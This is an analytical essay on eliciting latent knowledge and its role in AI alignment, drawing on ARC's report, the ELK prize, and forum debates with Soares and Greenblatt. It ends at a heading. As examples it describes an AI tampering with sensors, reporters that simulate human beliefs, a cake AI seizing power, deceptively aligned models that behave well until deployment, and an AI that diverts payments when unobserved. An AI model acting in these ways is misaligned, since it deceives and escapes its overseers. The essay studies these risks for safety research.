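# How central is eliciting latent knowledge to AI alignment?

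## The problem and what it means to call it central

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world, even when humans cannot check the answer. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend. The name and the standard statement of the problem come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research organisation.

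Christiano and his co-authors called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) central to alignment. Whether they were right depends on how AI systems work, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about that. It also depends on what "central" means, because the word covers several claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

### The SmartVault

The report's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate well, so the owner trains an AI to do it. The core of this AI is a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show if the building carries them out. People watch the predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then tries many action sequences,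 and the building carries out the one that this second model scores highest.

The weakness is that the score depends only on what the camera will show. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal scores well, but so does one that replaces the diamond with a fake or feeds the camera a false picture. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander imagines a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. The human observer sees a diamond and rates the outcome as good, so training pushes the AI towards helping thieves tape photographs to the lens. The thief hasn't defeated the AI, which produced the good-looking footage its training rewarded.

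An owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it, since a capable enough planner may find a way around any set of sensors. They also think that having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system is a bad position to be in. They propose instead to extract information about the tampering from the predictor, which must somehow represent it in order to forecast correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken it.

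*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that it has no formal definition of what it means for a predictor to "know" something. It uses three informal signs instead: the model can use the words of the question as people use them, the true answer is unambiguous, and the fact helps the model make its predictions. A predictor that forecasts the footage correctly because it internally represents a convincing fake easily meets these criteria. The report also limits itself to narrow elicitation, which means getting true answers only to questions that humans already understand and that have unambiguous answers. If the thief used some physical principle unknown to science, the AI does not have to explain it, but it does have to answer "no" when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

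### Two reporters that look alike

To get such answers, ARC's researchers add a reporter, which answers people's questions by using the predictor's internal computation. The obvious way to train it is to collect cases simple enough for people to be sure of the facts. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault, and any tampering it attempts is clumsy enough for people to notice. People label these cases and train the reporter to match the labels, hoping it will still answer correctly in cases too complicated for them to follow.

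At least two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. The direct translator translates what the predictor represents about the world into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a human would believe after looking at the same footage and the same actions. The human's belief is correct on every training case, so the two reporters give the same answers. Their answers differ only when the footage would mislead a human, and the owner wanted a reporter for those cases. If the labellers get even a few cases wrong, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and scores higher than the direct translator.

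Christiano and colleagues say that it is not obvious whether training would produce the human simulator, and that nothing in the method rules it out. That possibility is enough for them to reject the method, because they want a worst-case solution, one that works however training shapes the model's internals.

The direct translator is easy to describe but hard to specify. Suppose the predictor keeps a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The translator would search the points for the diamond, then look up which of the human's categories its location falls under. That is simple for someone who already knows what the predictor's variables stand for, but nobody knows this for a trained neural network. Finding which parts of an AI's model of the world correspond to human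 concepts is called ontology identification. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats the tidy case, in which an AI thinks in atoms and people think in objects, as a useful picture but an unlikely one. It is more concerned with messy mismatches, where the pieces inside the AI are nothing a person would recognise as a concept.

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement, calls this mapping between the AI's model of the world and the human's "the core difficulty". The full report is more guarded. It names a further difficulty, which is that predictors may have learned to run goal-directed processes of their own. ARC was also unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved in ELK.

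### What ARC's researchers claimed

The wording varies in strength. In the opening lines, ELK is a problem the authors "think is central to aligning powerful machine learning (ML) systems". A little later, it "appears to represent a core difficulty for alignment", which leaves room for others. The strongest wording comes near the end of the main text, where they call ELK a good candidate for a subproblem "hiding all the 'real meat' of the problem". But they call it only a candidate, and the heading above that passage describes ELK as "much narrower than 'alignment'".

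Christiano and colleagues make their more exact claims using a common division of alignment into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means having a training objective whose pursuit would be good. The SmartVault fails at this because an AI that perfectly pursues good-looking footage will tamper with the camera. Inner alignment means getting a trained system that pursues the objective, both during training and afterward. A vault AI could fail at this even with a flawless objective, for instance by behaving well in training as a means to some other end and then behaving differently once it is safe to do so. They say that a worst-case solution to ELK "may be sufficient" for outer alignment when combined with several other ideas, which they describe as still rough. They expect it to "put a significant dent" in inner alignment, but say that their plan, even if carried out perfectly, would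 leave a risk of AI systems that seek power once deployed.

They also list what work on ELK leaves out, which includes much of what alignment theorists had been doing until then. Researchers on ELK do not engage with the complexity or incoherence of human values, or worry about the incentives of powerful optimisers. They do not try to clarify agency or corrigibility (roughly, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off). They also leave aside milder forms of optimisation, Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it), the design of a philosophically competent reasoner, the analysis of counterfactuals, and decision theory (the study of rational choice). More surprisingly for a project about honest answers, they do not try to define honesty, or to say what it means to really understand what a model is doing.

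*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* expects some of these topics to come up again during the work, and bets that questions about them will be easier to pose and answer when a concrete situation requires it. A reader who thinks the real difficulty of alignment lies in human values or corrigibility will instead see the list as the hard parts of the problem, and ELK as what is left over.

### Four meanings of "central"

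Someone who calls ELK central may be making any of these claims:

- Sufficiency: a solution to ELK would nearly suffice for alignment.
- Necessity: every safe plan for powerful AI must either solve ELK or avoid it.
- Difficulty: ELK holds most of what makes alignment hard.
- Priority: ELK is the best problem for researchers to work on.

ARC's researchers lean towards all four, though not with equal confidence. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (Karnofsky, 2022) gives an intuitive case for sufficiency. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, points out that if an AI honestly tells its overseers whether they have missed anything that would change their minds, they can detect many other problems, though not necessarily fix them. For necessity, Christiano and colleagues write that people will "need to deal with or avoid" the risk of powerful AI systems knowing crucial facts that they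 do not report. The words "or avoid" make this claim easy to accept, since even someone who expects to avoid the risk by using weaker AI can agree with it.

Many people will accept some of these claims and reject others. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, thinks that ELK does little about the hard part of the problem, because an AI's abilities may suddenly grow beyond what any reporter built for an earlier stage can handle. He therefore rejects sufficiency and difficulty, but he could still accept necessity, since a person can believe that overseers must know what their AI knows and also that knowing it will not be enough to keep them safe. An optimist might accept sufficiency and reject difficulty, believing that solving ELK would settle nearly everything and will turn out to be easy.

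Priority is the loosest of the four, because it depends on whether people can make progress as well as what that progress would be worth. ARC's researchers argued that they could test many training strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. Somebody who agreed that ELK holds most of the difficulty could still think a worst-case solution impossible and work on something else. Karnofsky comes close to the reverse. He recommends ELK as an "important enough piece" of the picture to be especially worth learning about, partly because the exercise is self-contained and needs little prior reading. But he says it is not clear how relevant the issue will be in practice.

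The difficulty claim sounds like a matter of quantity, and a little arithmetic shows what it commits a person to. The numbers here are purely illustrative and are nobody's forecast. Suppose that success requires a solution to ELK, which has probability p, and then a solution to everything else in alignment, which has probability q once ELK is out of the way. The chance of success is p × q. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so each part's logarithm measures how much that part takes away from the chance of success, and ELK's share of the difficulty is

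log p / (log p + log q).

If p is 0.2 and q is 0.8, the chance of success is 0.16, the natural logarithms of p and q are about −1.61 and −0.22, and ELK's share is about 88%. If q is instead 0.05, the chance of success drops to 0.01 and ELK's share drops to about 35%, although ELK is exactly as hard as before. So establishing the difficulty claim requires showing both that ELK is hard and that the rest is comparatively easy. Soares disagrees with ARC on the second point.

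The share also shrinks if ELK is easy. It is about 32% when p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, so optimism about ELK and pessimism about everything else can lead to nearly the same figure.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a solution. Someone might assign 0.2 to a method that works for any model training could produce, and 0.9 to one that works on the models companies will actually build. The formula also holds only if safety requires solving ELK. If people can reach a safe position using AI whose work they can check, a low p lowers their chances much less than the product suggests.

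### Who expects things to go well, and why

The report uses these two escapes to roughly classify people who are optimistic about alignment in practice. Christiano and colleagues think that such people implicitly believe in one or the other.

Some believe that ELK will be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent AI. Training on questions that people can answer may carry over to questions they can't. Another method may also work, such as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a network's internal computations directly. On this view, the mismatch between the AI's concepts and human ones never causes serious problems.

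Others accept that ELK will be a problem for superintelligent systems, but expect to manage without such systems until weaker AI has helped to reach a more stable situation, perhaps by solving alignment. People would train the weaker AI by methods that break a task into pieces a human can understand. These include debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems.

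One further position is that ELK will be a real problem in practice but that people can leave it unsolved. ARC's researchers had met nobody who held this view. They illustrate it with a complicated factory that AI systems are building in Tanzania. The humans cannot tell whether the factory is making nanodrones to kill them, and they either keep trusting it anyway or settle into a permanent arms race against their own AI.

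The empty position is the report's best argument that ELK is necessary. The evidence that no one holds it is informal, since it depends on whom the authors had talked to by the end of 2021, but the position is unattractive enough that the lack of supporters is no surprise. The argument gives little support to the report's other claims. Both groups of optimists can accept that ELK is necessary while denying that most of the difficulty lies there, and the map leaves out pessimists, who may think that people will solve ELK and fail at alignment anyway.

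### The prize and the questions it raised

ELK became widely known among alignment researchers through a contest in early 2022. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had described so far. A counterexample is a consistent, describable situation in which a proposed method yields a reporter that hides something it knows. Entrants could win without solving the problem if they forced ARC to think of a new way for their proposal to fail, and ARC conceded that such failures "may or may not come up in practice". At the time, ARC consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, and Karnofsky wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire.

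The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals in the first round and paid out $70,000. Karnofsky's entries would have earned $15,000, but his seat on the board made him ineligible. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC had received 197 proposals by the end and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. The largest prizes were $20,000, well short of the maximum on offer. ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries but found that most of them explored approaches it had already considered. This may mean that there are few obvious ideas, or only that the entrants had all just read the same report, which describes ARC's own attempts.

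Other groups repeated the claim in much the same words. The research group EleutherAI writes on its project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that the problem "seems to capture a core difficulty in alignment". A contest and a following show that people found the problem interesting, which is at most evidence about its priority. A small prediction market, *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026*, at one point put the chance at 74%. Under its terms, ELK stops being a major problem if someone finds a worst-case solution that is fairly easy to use, shows that ELK stays easy or unnecessary up to superhuman AI, or identifies a much simpler subproblem as the real crux. The person who wrote the question also decides the answer, so the price reflects traders' guesses about that person's opinion.

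Many newcomers were unsure what they were working on. One contestant, who later reviewed the report on the forum LessWrong, remembered people in Berkeley asking whether ELK was the whole alignment problem and what would remain once it was solved. They wondered how anyone would get such a powerful predictor before it overpowered humanity. Some asked whether the reporter would have to be superintelligent to read a superintelligent predictor, in which case it would need to be aligned too. The reviewer thought the report should have included more on how ELK fits into a larger plan. Christiano replied briefly in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* that ARC hopes to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose, and that ELK would supply the facts people need to judge those actions well.

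## From honest answers to a safe training goal

ARC hopes to train AI systems on how much people like their proposed actions. This builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers already use. In RLHF, people rate what an AI system proposes, and training makes highly rated proposals more likely. Christiano thinks RLHF is all ARC needs if the raters know everything the system knows about a proposal. ELK is for cases where the system knows something about a proposal that the raters don't.

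A commenter on *Is ELK enough?*, a forum post about the limits of the idea, describes how this would work. A planner proposes actions. Raters ask the reporter about the probable consequences and rate the actions based on its answers, and the planner is trained on the ratings. In the SmartVault, a plan to tape a photograph over the camera would score badly, so training would no longer push the AI towards tampering.

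That is the core of the argument that ELK would nearly solve outer alignment. But the raters still have to know what to ask and turn the answers into a score, even when a plan's effects reach far into the future. Christiano and colleagues sketch a longer proposal that tries to deal with both problems.

### The cake-making AI

As a deliberately silly example, suppose the most efficient way to train extremely intelligent AI turns out to be rewarding it for delicious cakes. An AI called Cakey bakes cakes and gets a score from 1 to 10 for each. Once it is clever enough, it launches a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces people to rate its cakes 10 forever. The cake scores stand in for any reward that depends on consequences. The aim is to obtain the skills and knowledge Cakey would have developed and let people use them for something good, without ever training an AI to maximise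 cake scores.

The plan begins with a search for instructions that would let a person, with AI help, make cakes as good as Cakey's. The search relies on imitative generalisation, which Barnes (2021) explains with photographs of dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. The labellers don't know the breeds, but they have some labelled photographs in which every husky stands on snow. They need labels for new photographs in which some huskies stand on grass. A neural network trained on the labelled set may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky". The rule that a husky is a big, fluffy, wolfish dog fits the labelled photographs equally well, and any person would find it more believable.

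Imitative generalisation puts that human judgement to work. A search procedure tries many sets of instructions, z, and looks for the one with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

Here P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a person following them would assign to the correct label yᵢ for photograph xᵢ. The two husky rules do equally well on the sum, so the more plausible one gets the higher total score. If people found the wolf rule 1,000 times more plausible, for example, its score would be higher by log 1,000, or about 6.9. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate those labels. Because people apply the rule to the new photographs themselves, nobody has to trust a neural network to extend it from snow to grass.

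For a serious task, the instructions would be far too long for one person to read. Amplification is meant to help by giving the person AI assistants that take on parts of the work, such as finding the passages that matter for a particular question. Christiano and his co-authors call a person with this help an "amplified human".

The form the instructions could take is less clear. Barnes thinks text might be enough for dog breeds but doubts that it could convey how proteins fold. She suggests a neural network with notes attached, such as a note that a certain neuron detects dogs' ears. People could then reject a network in which the snow detector alone activates the husky detector. She doesn't know what kind of notes would let a person access all of a network's knowledge, and she calls the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

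In Cakey's case, the most useful instruction might be to run a certain physics simulation. A person who runs it can plan superb cakes without knowing whether anybody in the simulated future is alive. The plan therefore needs ELK to find a mapping from the opaque model the search found to concepts people care about, such as "people" and "alive".

The amplified human uses the simulation and the mapping to score predicted futures. Roughly, a future scores well if it keeps people safe, keeps options open, and lets future people decide what should happen in the world. A reward model then learns to reproduce the scores, and developers use it to train a new AI, Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey. Inner alignment remains a separate problem for the new AI.

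### Why the mapping looks hardest

Christiano and colleagues write that they explored many of the more obvious hard cases for each part of the plan and "currently believe" that ELK contains much of the difficulty. This judgement is theoretical, and the plan's design partly explains it. Barnes lists several open problems for imitative generalisation, including the search itself, because a long text can't be optimised by gradient descent. Her biggest worry is whether people could understand what the search finds, and Cakey's plan leaves that problem to ELK.

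A comment on *notes on learning the prior*, a forum essay about the same technique, similarly argues that safety requires "something like ELK" to make the model act only on the knowledge people can read, unless that knowledge is close enough to everything the model knows.

Theory also provides some support. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) model the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what in an environment, what the AI observes and what earns it reward. They call an answer honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable. In their model, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable AI reproduces the evaluator's beliefs. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some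 elsewhere, a method that selects AI systems only by their training performance may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

This is a general proof of what ARC's researchers had argued by example with the SmartVault. It shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how often it would happen. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the AI, or that favour the honest reporter for reasons other than its score. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the evaluator divide the world into the same variables, so their result means that honest answers are hard to guarantee even when the AI's concepts already match human ones. How much harder a mismatch would make the problem is still an open question.

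### What the raters need to know

Scoring futures looks easy by comparison only if simple facts are enough to do it. Christiano and colleagues think they probably are, because they see a good future as something like a safe diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can decide later what they ultimately want. The raters don't need correct answers in ambiguous cases, because if it ever becomes ambiguous whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong.

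People overseeing an AI need a way to check whether the ordinary explanation for what they see is true. Suppose the predicted footage shows a family living happily at home. In the ordinary explanation, the AI met the family's needs, they went on with their lives, and a working camera recorded them. The footage would look the same if the camera were pointing at a film of the family, if the people were actors or automata, or if tiny computers were controlling some of their neurons. In each of these alternatives, somebody had to work hard to make things look normal. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from the others. It could even attribute the family's healthy appearance to chance, because that answer would be enough to alarm the overseers.

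The same test works for questions that sound philosophical. An AI might represent the world as constantly changing physical fields with no lasting objects. If a woman asks it whether the chair in front of her is the one she sat on a minute ago, it should say yes, because in her terms the chair's persistence explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. But if someone had swapped the chair at 7:05 for a copy chosen to match, the AI would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That answer would be just as wrong if the person had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time. People can argue about whether that is still the same chair, but its appearance clearly has an unusual cause.

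A strawberry that an AI makes from scratch is a harder case, because nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. But a rater can ask where the strawberry came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. The AI can't truthfully give that history for a strawberry it has just assembled.

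The reporter can still leave out some strange causes. If Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron, the reporter can call his choice random, because Alice had no better explanation for it. But if she asks for the capital of France, and a machine in a hollowed-out part of Bob's brain produces "Paris", the reporter must not say that he learned it at school, because Alice has a definite idea of why people know such things, and in this case it is false.

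Even a perfect translator could fail to give the raters the simple facts. *Is ELK enough?* gives an example in which the AI evaluates a plan that would feed false data to all its sensors from then on. The real diamond would no longer affect anything the predictor has to forecast, so an efficient predictor could stop tracking it and use the same variable for the fake diamond on the screen. An honest translation of that variable would be "yes, the diamond is in the vault", even after a thief had taken it.

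The owner can catch this by asking whether the sensors have been tampered with. But a plan might instead build a second, smarter AI, and the predictor could foresee only that the footage will look fine, not what that AI will do. The predictor might then be unable to predict tampering either, so the owner would have to ask whether the plan builds such an AI. The right question can expose each trick, but only if someone thinks to ask it.

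One reader of the post objected that an AI can't exploit facts it doesn't know. The author replied that the danger comes from a separate planner, which may know things the predictor never works out. The author agreed, though, that the examples wouldn't really apply to a design in which the planner, predictor and reporter share most of their computation. So the raters need a reporter connected to whatever part of the system chooses the plan, but the SmartVault's reporter reads only the predictor.

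### Leaving the judgement to later people

Judging whether a distant future is good takes more than knowing that people are alive and well tomorrow. Someone might have to decide whether an alien form of life has moral value, which may require concepts nobody has yet. Christiano and colleagues would handle this with indirect normativity, which defines an AI's goal by a procedure instead of a list of values. A person looks only 24 hours ahead. She asks the reporter about the people she might become by then, and picks as her delegate the one whose decisions she trusts most. That delegate picks another in the same way, and so on for a long time. The AI predicts what each delegate would say, so nobody has to live through all those days first. It then takes the action it predicts the last delegate would like best.

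The original illustration has two actions, locking the door tonight or leaving it unlocked, and one fact, that the person behind the unlocked door misses a meal. The rest of the story below is invented to show how the rounds work.

1. Anna asks about tomorrow. If the AI locks the door, she will sleep well and eat breakfast. If it doesn't, someone will come in and eat her food. Both future Annas are otherwise safe and are who they appear to be. Anna prefers the one who has eaten, and delegates to her.
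2. The AI predicts whom the well-fed Anna would choose from the people she might be a day later. One has stayed at home and another has been talking to the neighbours. She chooses the better-informed one.
3. That Anna chooses a version of herself who has gone on to find out who tried the door. It was a neighbour whose heating had failed, and he fell ill after a night in the cold. Asked to rate tonight's two actions, this last Anna gives 3 to locking the door and 8 to leaving it open.

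The AI leaves the door open. Anna would have locked it based on what she could judge tonight, but she got a better decision by trusting someone who knew more. Choosing whom to trust is separate from choosing what to do, which is why the last delegate could prefer leaving the door open even though every delegate in the chain was in the world where it was locked.

A realistic version would be messier. The future is uncertain, so each person would choose a probability distribution over delegates, and someone would have to decide how to combine their preferences. The AI would also need to answer conditional questions, such as what Anna would say next week if it took one action now and a different one later. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether that is a reasonable thing to ask of it. They also list four assumptions without which the procedure makes little sense:

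- AI can keep people safe and fairly happy without much trouble while it gathers influence and keeps options open.
- People accept a future in which AI mostly waits for later generations to work out what is good, and meanwhile looks after the basics as people understand them now.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can reason correctly about their situation.

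The proposal in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't require any AI to predict in detail what people in the far future will want. The AI only has to keep them safe, acquire influence on their behalf, and use it as they wish once they have decided. An AI that seeks power for itself must already plan to gain resources that its future copies will use to gain more, and the proposal rests on the hope that much the same reasoning will work here. According to the paper, a good outcome depends on an AI that is as clever as its unaligned competitors, competent enough at reasoning about people, and honest about the futures it predicts, and ELK supplies only the honesty.

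### Errors along the chain

Small mistakes could add up. Suppose each daily handover has an independent 0.1% chance of permanently spoiling the chain. The chance that the chain is still sound is then about 69% after a year (0.999³⁶⁵) and under 3% after ten years. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out people's ability to notice and recover from mistakes, which matters a great deal in ordinary life.

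Christiano and colleagues accept the risk as essentially inevitable. They argue that people already decide each day what sort of person to become tomorrow, and that any hope of their ending up with good values depends on the same kind of chain. This is a fair answer to the objection that delegation makes matters worse, but it does little to address the doubt that people left to themselves would end up with good values. In a later discussion, one of the co-authors admitted to not having much confidence that people would do it well.

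The fourth assumption is also open to doubt. One reader asked what would happen to people who sincerely want to hurt others and would resist losing that wish. ARC replied that it isn't trying to replace moral reflection, and that people should decide for themselves when and how AI takes part in it. This reply treats the question as outside alignment, which is reasonable if alignment means getting AI to do what people want. But under that definition, solving outer alignment could still lead to a bad future.

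### Manipulation the reporter would miss

Narrow elicitation can miss some manipulation, because the reporter may describe a cause as chance when people don't understand it. For example, a brilliant marketer who wants the universe full of paperclips might show Anna a ten-second advertisement that leads her, five years later, to decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote her life to making them. She is healthy and nobody has replaced her, so every question about the causes people understand gets a reassuring answer. If the AI defers to her considered opinion, it will help her make paperclips.

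One remedy would be a more ambitious ELK that could reveal whether something Anna would object to had influenced her. Christiano and colleagues doubt that their methods could do that, so they rely instead on such manipulation being rare. Suppose Anna is about to see one of, say, 1,000 advertisements and doesn't care which. If 999 of the resulting Annas would think a world of paperclips terrible and one would love it, the AI can side with the majority without anyone understanding how the one exceptional advertisement works.

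Going by what people would conclude in the majority of possible conditions can backfire. Suppose people stay sane only in one kind of air and lose their minds in any other, too slowly for an observer to notice. Most of the atmospheres an AI could consider would drive people mad, and averaging over them all would favour the conclusions those people reach. So the AI also needs a presumption in favour of the conditions that people evolved to live in. It can't simply favour whatever would happen by default, because a manipulator may have arranged the default.

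The AI might find it easier to make future people content than to do anything useful for them. To prevent this, the plan has people from outside a possible world rate it, so that the AI gains nothing by making its inhabitants easy to please. But the raters may not understand a world full of new technology and unfamiliar customs. If they rely instead on whether its inhabitants say they are happy, the AI again benefits from manipulating those inhabitants. One of the co-authors conceded this when a reader raised it, and agreed that ELK wouldn't directly help with manipulation. But the co-author expected the ratings to stay manageable, because people would compare only lives slightly different from their own, much as they do when they plan tomorrow.

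All of this requires the AI to say how things would have gone if it, or some adversary, had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues find it "fairly plausible" that this will remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK. This substantially qualifies the claim that ELK may be sufficient for outer alignment, because the training goal could still be unsafe even if the reporter worked perfectly.

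### Whether honest answers can stand in for a true objective

In 2022 Nate Soares described his understanding of a related plan by Ryan Greenblatt, who drew heavily on Christiano's ideas. The plan starts with a hypothetical perfect objective and a hypothetical perfect adversary who finds the situations in which an AI scores worst on that objective. It then replaces both with ELK, on the theory that training can correct any misbehaviour as soon as the AI is even slightly aware of it.

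A commenter asked how ELK could replace the perfect objective. The commenter argued that penalising an AI for knowingly deceiving people will at best produce an AI that may well still deceive them without knowing it. The lazy predictor is an example, because it loses track of the diamond and so has no knowledge of it to report.

Christiano replied with a brief summary of indirect normativity. ARC hoped to use ELK to choose actions that keep people safe, give them time and space to develop, and lead to outcomes that future people would approve of, mainly by keeping options open until those people know what they want. He foresaw two or three big difficulties with this step and expected others. But he thought it was fairly unlikely to be the weakest step, and expected that if the plan failed, it would fail at an earlier one. This step could still be weak, since he was only comparing it with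 the others. His reply also doesn't fully answer the commenter, because predictions about what future people will approve of are limited by what the AI keeps track of.

*elk shaving*, a sceptical forum post, raises the more basic question of how trusting the reporter's answer differs from trusting the whole AI not to deceive anyone. If ELK were solved, people would trust the reporter because of how they had trained it, and they wouldn't have to trust the planner. Until such a training method exists, the post's doubt is reasonable.

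Another commenter suggested treating ELK as one component of good human feedback, and how large a component depends on how ELK is defined. If a solution must give people a correct understanding of everything that matters about a plan, including any manipulation, then ELK solves nearly all of the problem, and something as simple as RLHF could solve the rest. ELK is then sufficient almost by definition, but no one has much idea how to build such a solution. Narrow elicitation is more manageable, but other methods must supply the delegates, the counterfactuals and the defence against manipulation. ARC's researchers chose the narrow version, so their case for sufficiency also depends on those methods.

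## Deceptive models and the objection that the hard part lies elsewhere

A good training goal doesn't guarantee a safe AI. Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey could earn perfect scores because it has adopted the goal people gave it, or because it has worked out that good scores will lead people to deploy it, after which it can pursue a different goal. In the second case it is deceptively aligned. Christiano and colleagues accept that their plan could produce such an AI in its last step, when developers train a new system on the reward model.

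They still expect work on ELK to help with this problem, and Ryan Greenblatt's plan depends on it doing so. Nate Soares thinks both efforts miss the most important difficulty, which is what happens when an AI's abilities suddenly grow far beyond its training.

### Choosing between policies with the same score

Deceptive alignment resembles the reporter problem. The direct translator and the human simulator get the same score in training, and so do a sincere AI and a deceptive one that is biding its time. Developers therefore need something other than the score to favour the honest policy (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation). They could use a regulariser, which is an extra penalty on some feature of the network, such as its size or how much computation it uses. Training then looks for the parameters θ with the lowest value of

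L(θ) + λR(θ),

where L is the training loss (a lower loss means a better score), R is the penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If two networks have the same loss, the one with the lower penalty wins.

Suppose that in the SmartVault both reporters have a loss of 0.10, the direct translator uses 40 units of computation, the human simulator uses 60, and λ is 0.001. The totals are 0.14 and 0.16, so training favours the translator. But if the labellers have made mistakes, and the simulator lowers its loss to 0.07 by copying them, its total falls to 0.13 and training favours the simulator instead. A deceptive AI has the same advantage. Because it is trying to look good, it will say whatever the raters will mark as correct, even when they are wrong, while a sincere AI loses points for contradicting them.

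The resemblance doesn't show that one penalty will solve both problems. The direct translator might need less computation because it reuses what the predictor has already worked out, while the simulator has to go through a person's reasoning about the footage. A sincere AI might also need less computation than a deceptive one, since a deceptive AI has to keep checking whether it is still in training, but that doesn't follow from the first comparison and needs its own argument. Christiano and his co-authors say only that the techniques for ELK would "likely be directly applicable" to deceptive alignment.

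They also suggest using imitative generalisation to learn what the agent knows instead of training the agent. Knowledge alone has no goals, so it can't wait for a chance to pursue them. But nobody has yet worked out what form such knowledge could take.

Narrow elicitation deals with things like diamonds and cameras, and Christiano and colleagues count it as an advantage that their questions don't concern what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is lying. The reporter therefore isn't asked directly whether the AI is plotting anything. It could still reveal a plot through its consequences, such as people losing control of a power station, as long as the AI has already predicted those consequences when someone asks.

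### Predictors that learn and plan

The SmartVault's predictor only forecasts what a camera will show. A more powerful one might train models or make plans of its own in order to forecast better. Christiano and colleagues say in an appendix that they have "very little idea" how hard ELK would then be. This case might be straightforward once someone has solved ontology identification, or it might contain most of the difficulty.

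Suppose the predictor encounters an unfamiliar machine in the vault and quickly trains a small model of how its parts move. The small model contains information about the machine but represents it in its own way, and the predictor may train a different model each time, so the reporter can't learn in advance how to translate them all. It would have to train an inner reporter each time, and its developers would want it to use whatever method solves ELK. But it could get the same score on the training questions by training the inner reporter to answer as a person would. Christiano and his co-authors call this the "meta-human-simulator".

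The predictor might also have a scratchpad and plan to do the calculations there that it expects to improve its forecasts. Christiano and colleagues are somewhat sceptical that ordinary training on questions would make such a system honest. A capable planner would probably recognise a question that couldn't have come up in training, and might answer it quite differently. This is close to deceptive alignment, and it would occur in the system that people rely on for honest answers.

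They have three rough ideas for dealing with these cases:

- People could locate the inner model and apply ELK to it directly.
- The system could provide evidence that its inner reporter is honest. For example, if the solution to ELK turned out to be choosing the fastest reporter that answers the training questions well, the system would have to show that it had chosen its inner reporter in the same way.
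- A good method might pass itself on to inner models without extra work, although this doesn't look very likely for any method they have considered.

ARC put the topic aside until it had solved the simpler case, because it is hard to say what an inner reporter should do before anyone knows how to train an outer one. That order is sensible, but it means much of the expected help with inner alignment depends on an extension ARC had barely begun to study.

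### Greenblatt's plan

Greenblatt's plan uses ELK against deception more directly, by catching misbehaviour during training as soon as the AI knows about it. In Soares's account, written after several rounds of argument with Greenblatt, the plan makes three assumptions about the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at about the human level or above:

- Developers will produce AGI with something like gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters to lower its loss, while the network's design stays fixed.
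- They will be able to train it for almost any objective they want without falling behind their competitors.
- Most of its gains in ability will come from something like gradient descent. Greenblatt had some hope of extending the plan to other sources of ability.

Elicited knowledge has to replace both the plan's perfect objective and its perfect adversary, which Soares calls the Devil. Suppose an AI that handles a company's payments would divert money if it thought nobody would check. The Devil would construct a situation in which the AI does this, and the perfect objective would give that behaviour a low score. With ELK, developers would instead search for situations in which, according to the reporter, the AI knows the money is going to the wrong account, and then train the AI not to send it there. They wouldn't need a complete description of good behaviour, but the reporter would have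 to detect the AI's knowledge very early.

The search is difficult because an AI might misbehave only when it can tell it has left training. Developers can show it fake bank records, but they would struggle to fake a world where it already controls most banks. One alternative in Soares's summary is to alter the AI's internal state so that it acts as though it were deployed.

The plan also aims only for an AI that works well in situations like those in its training and avoids catastrophe elsewhere, without promising that it will be useful there. Soares thinks this leaves out a large part of the problem. He also doubts that developers will be able to choose how the first AGI learns from the start, since it might come from an experimental system that keeps learning under many different objectives.

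### The sharp left turn

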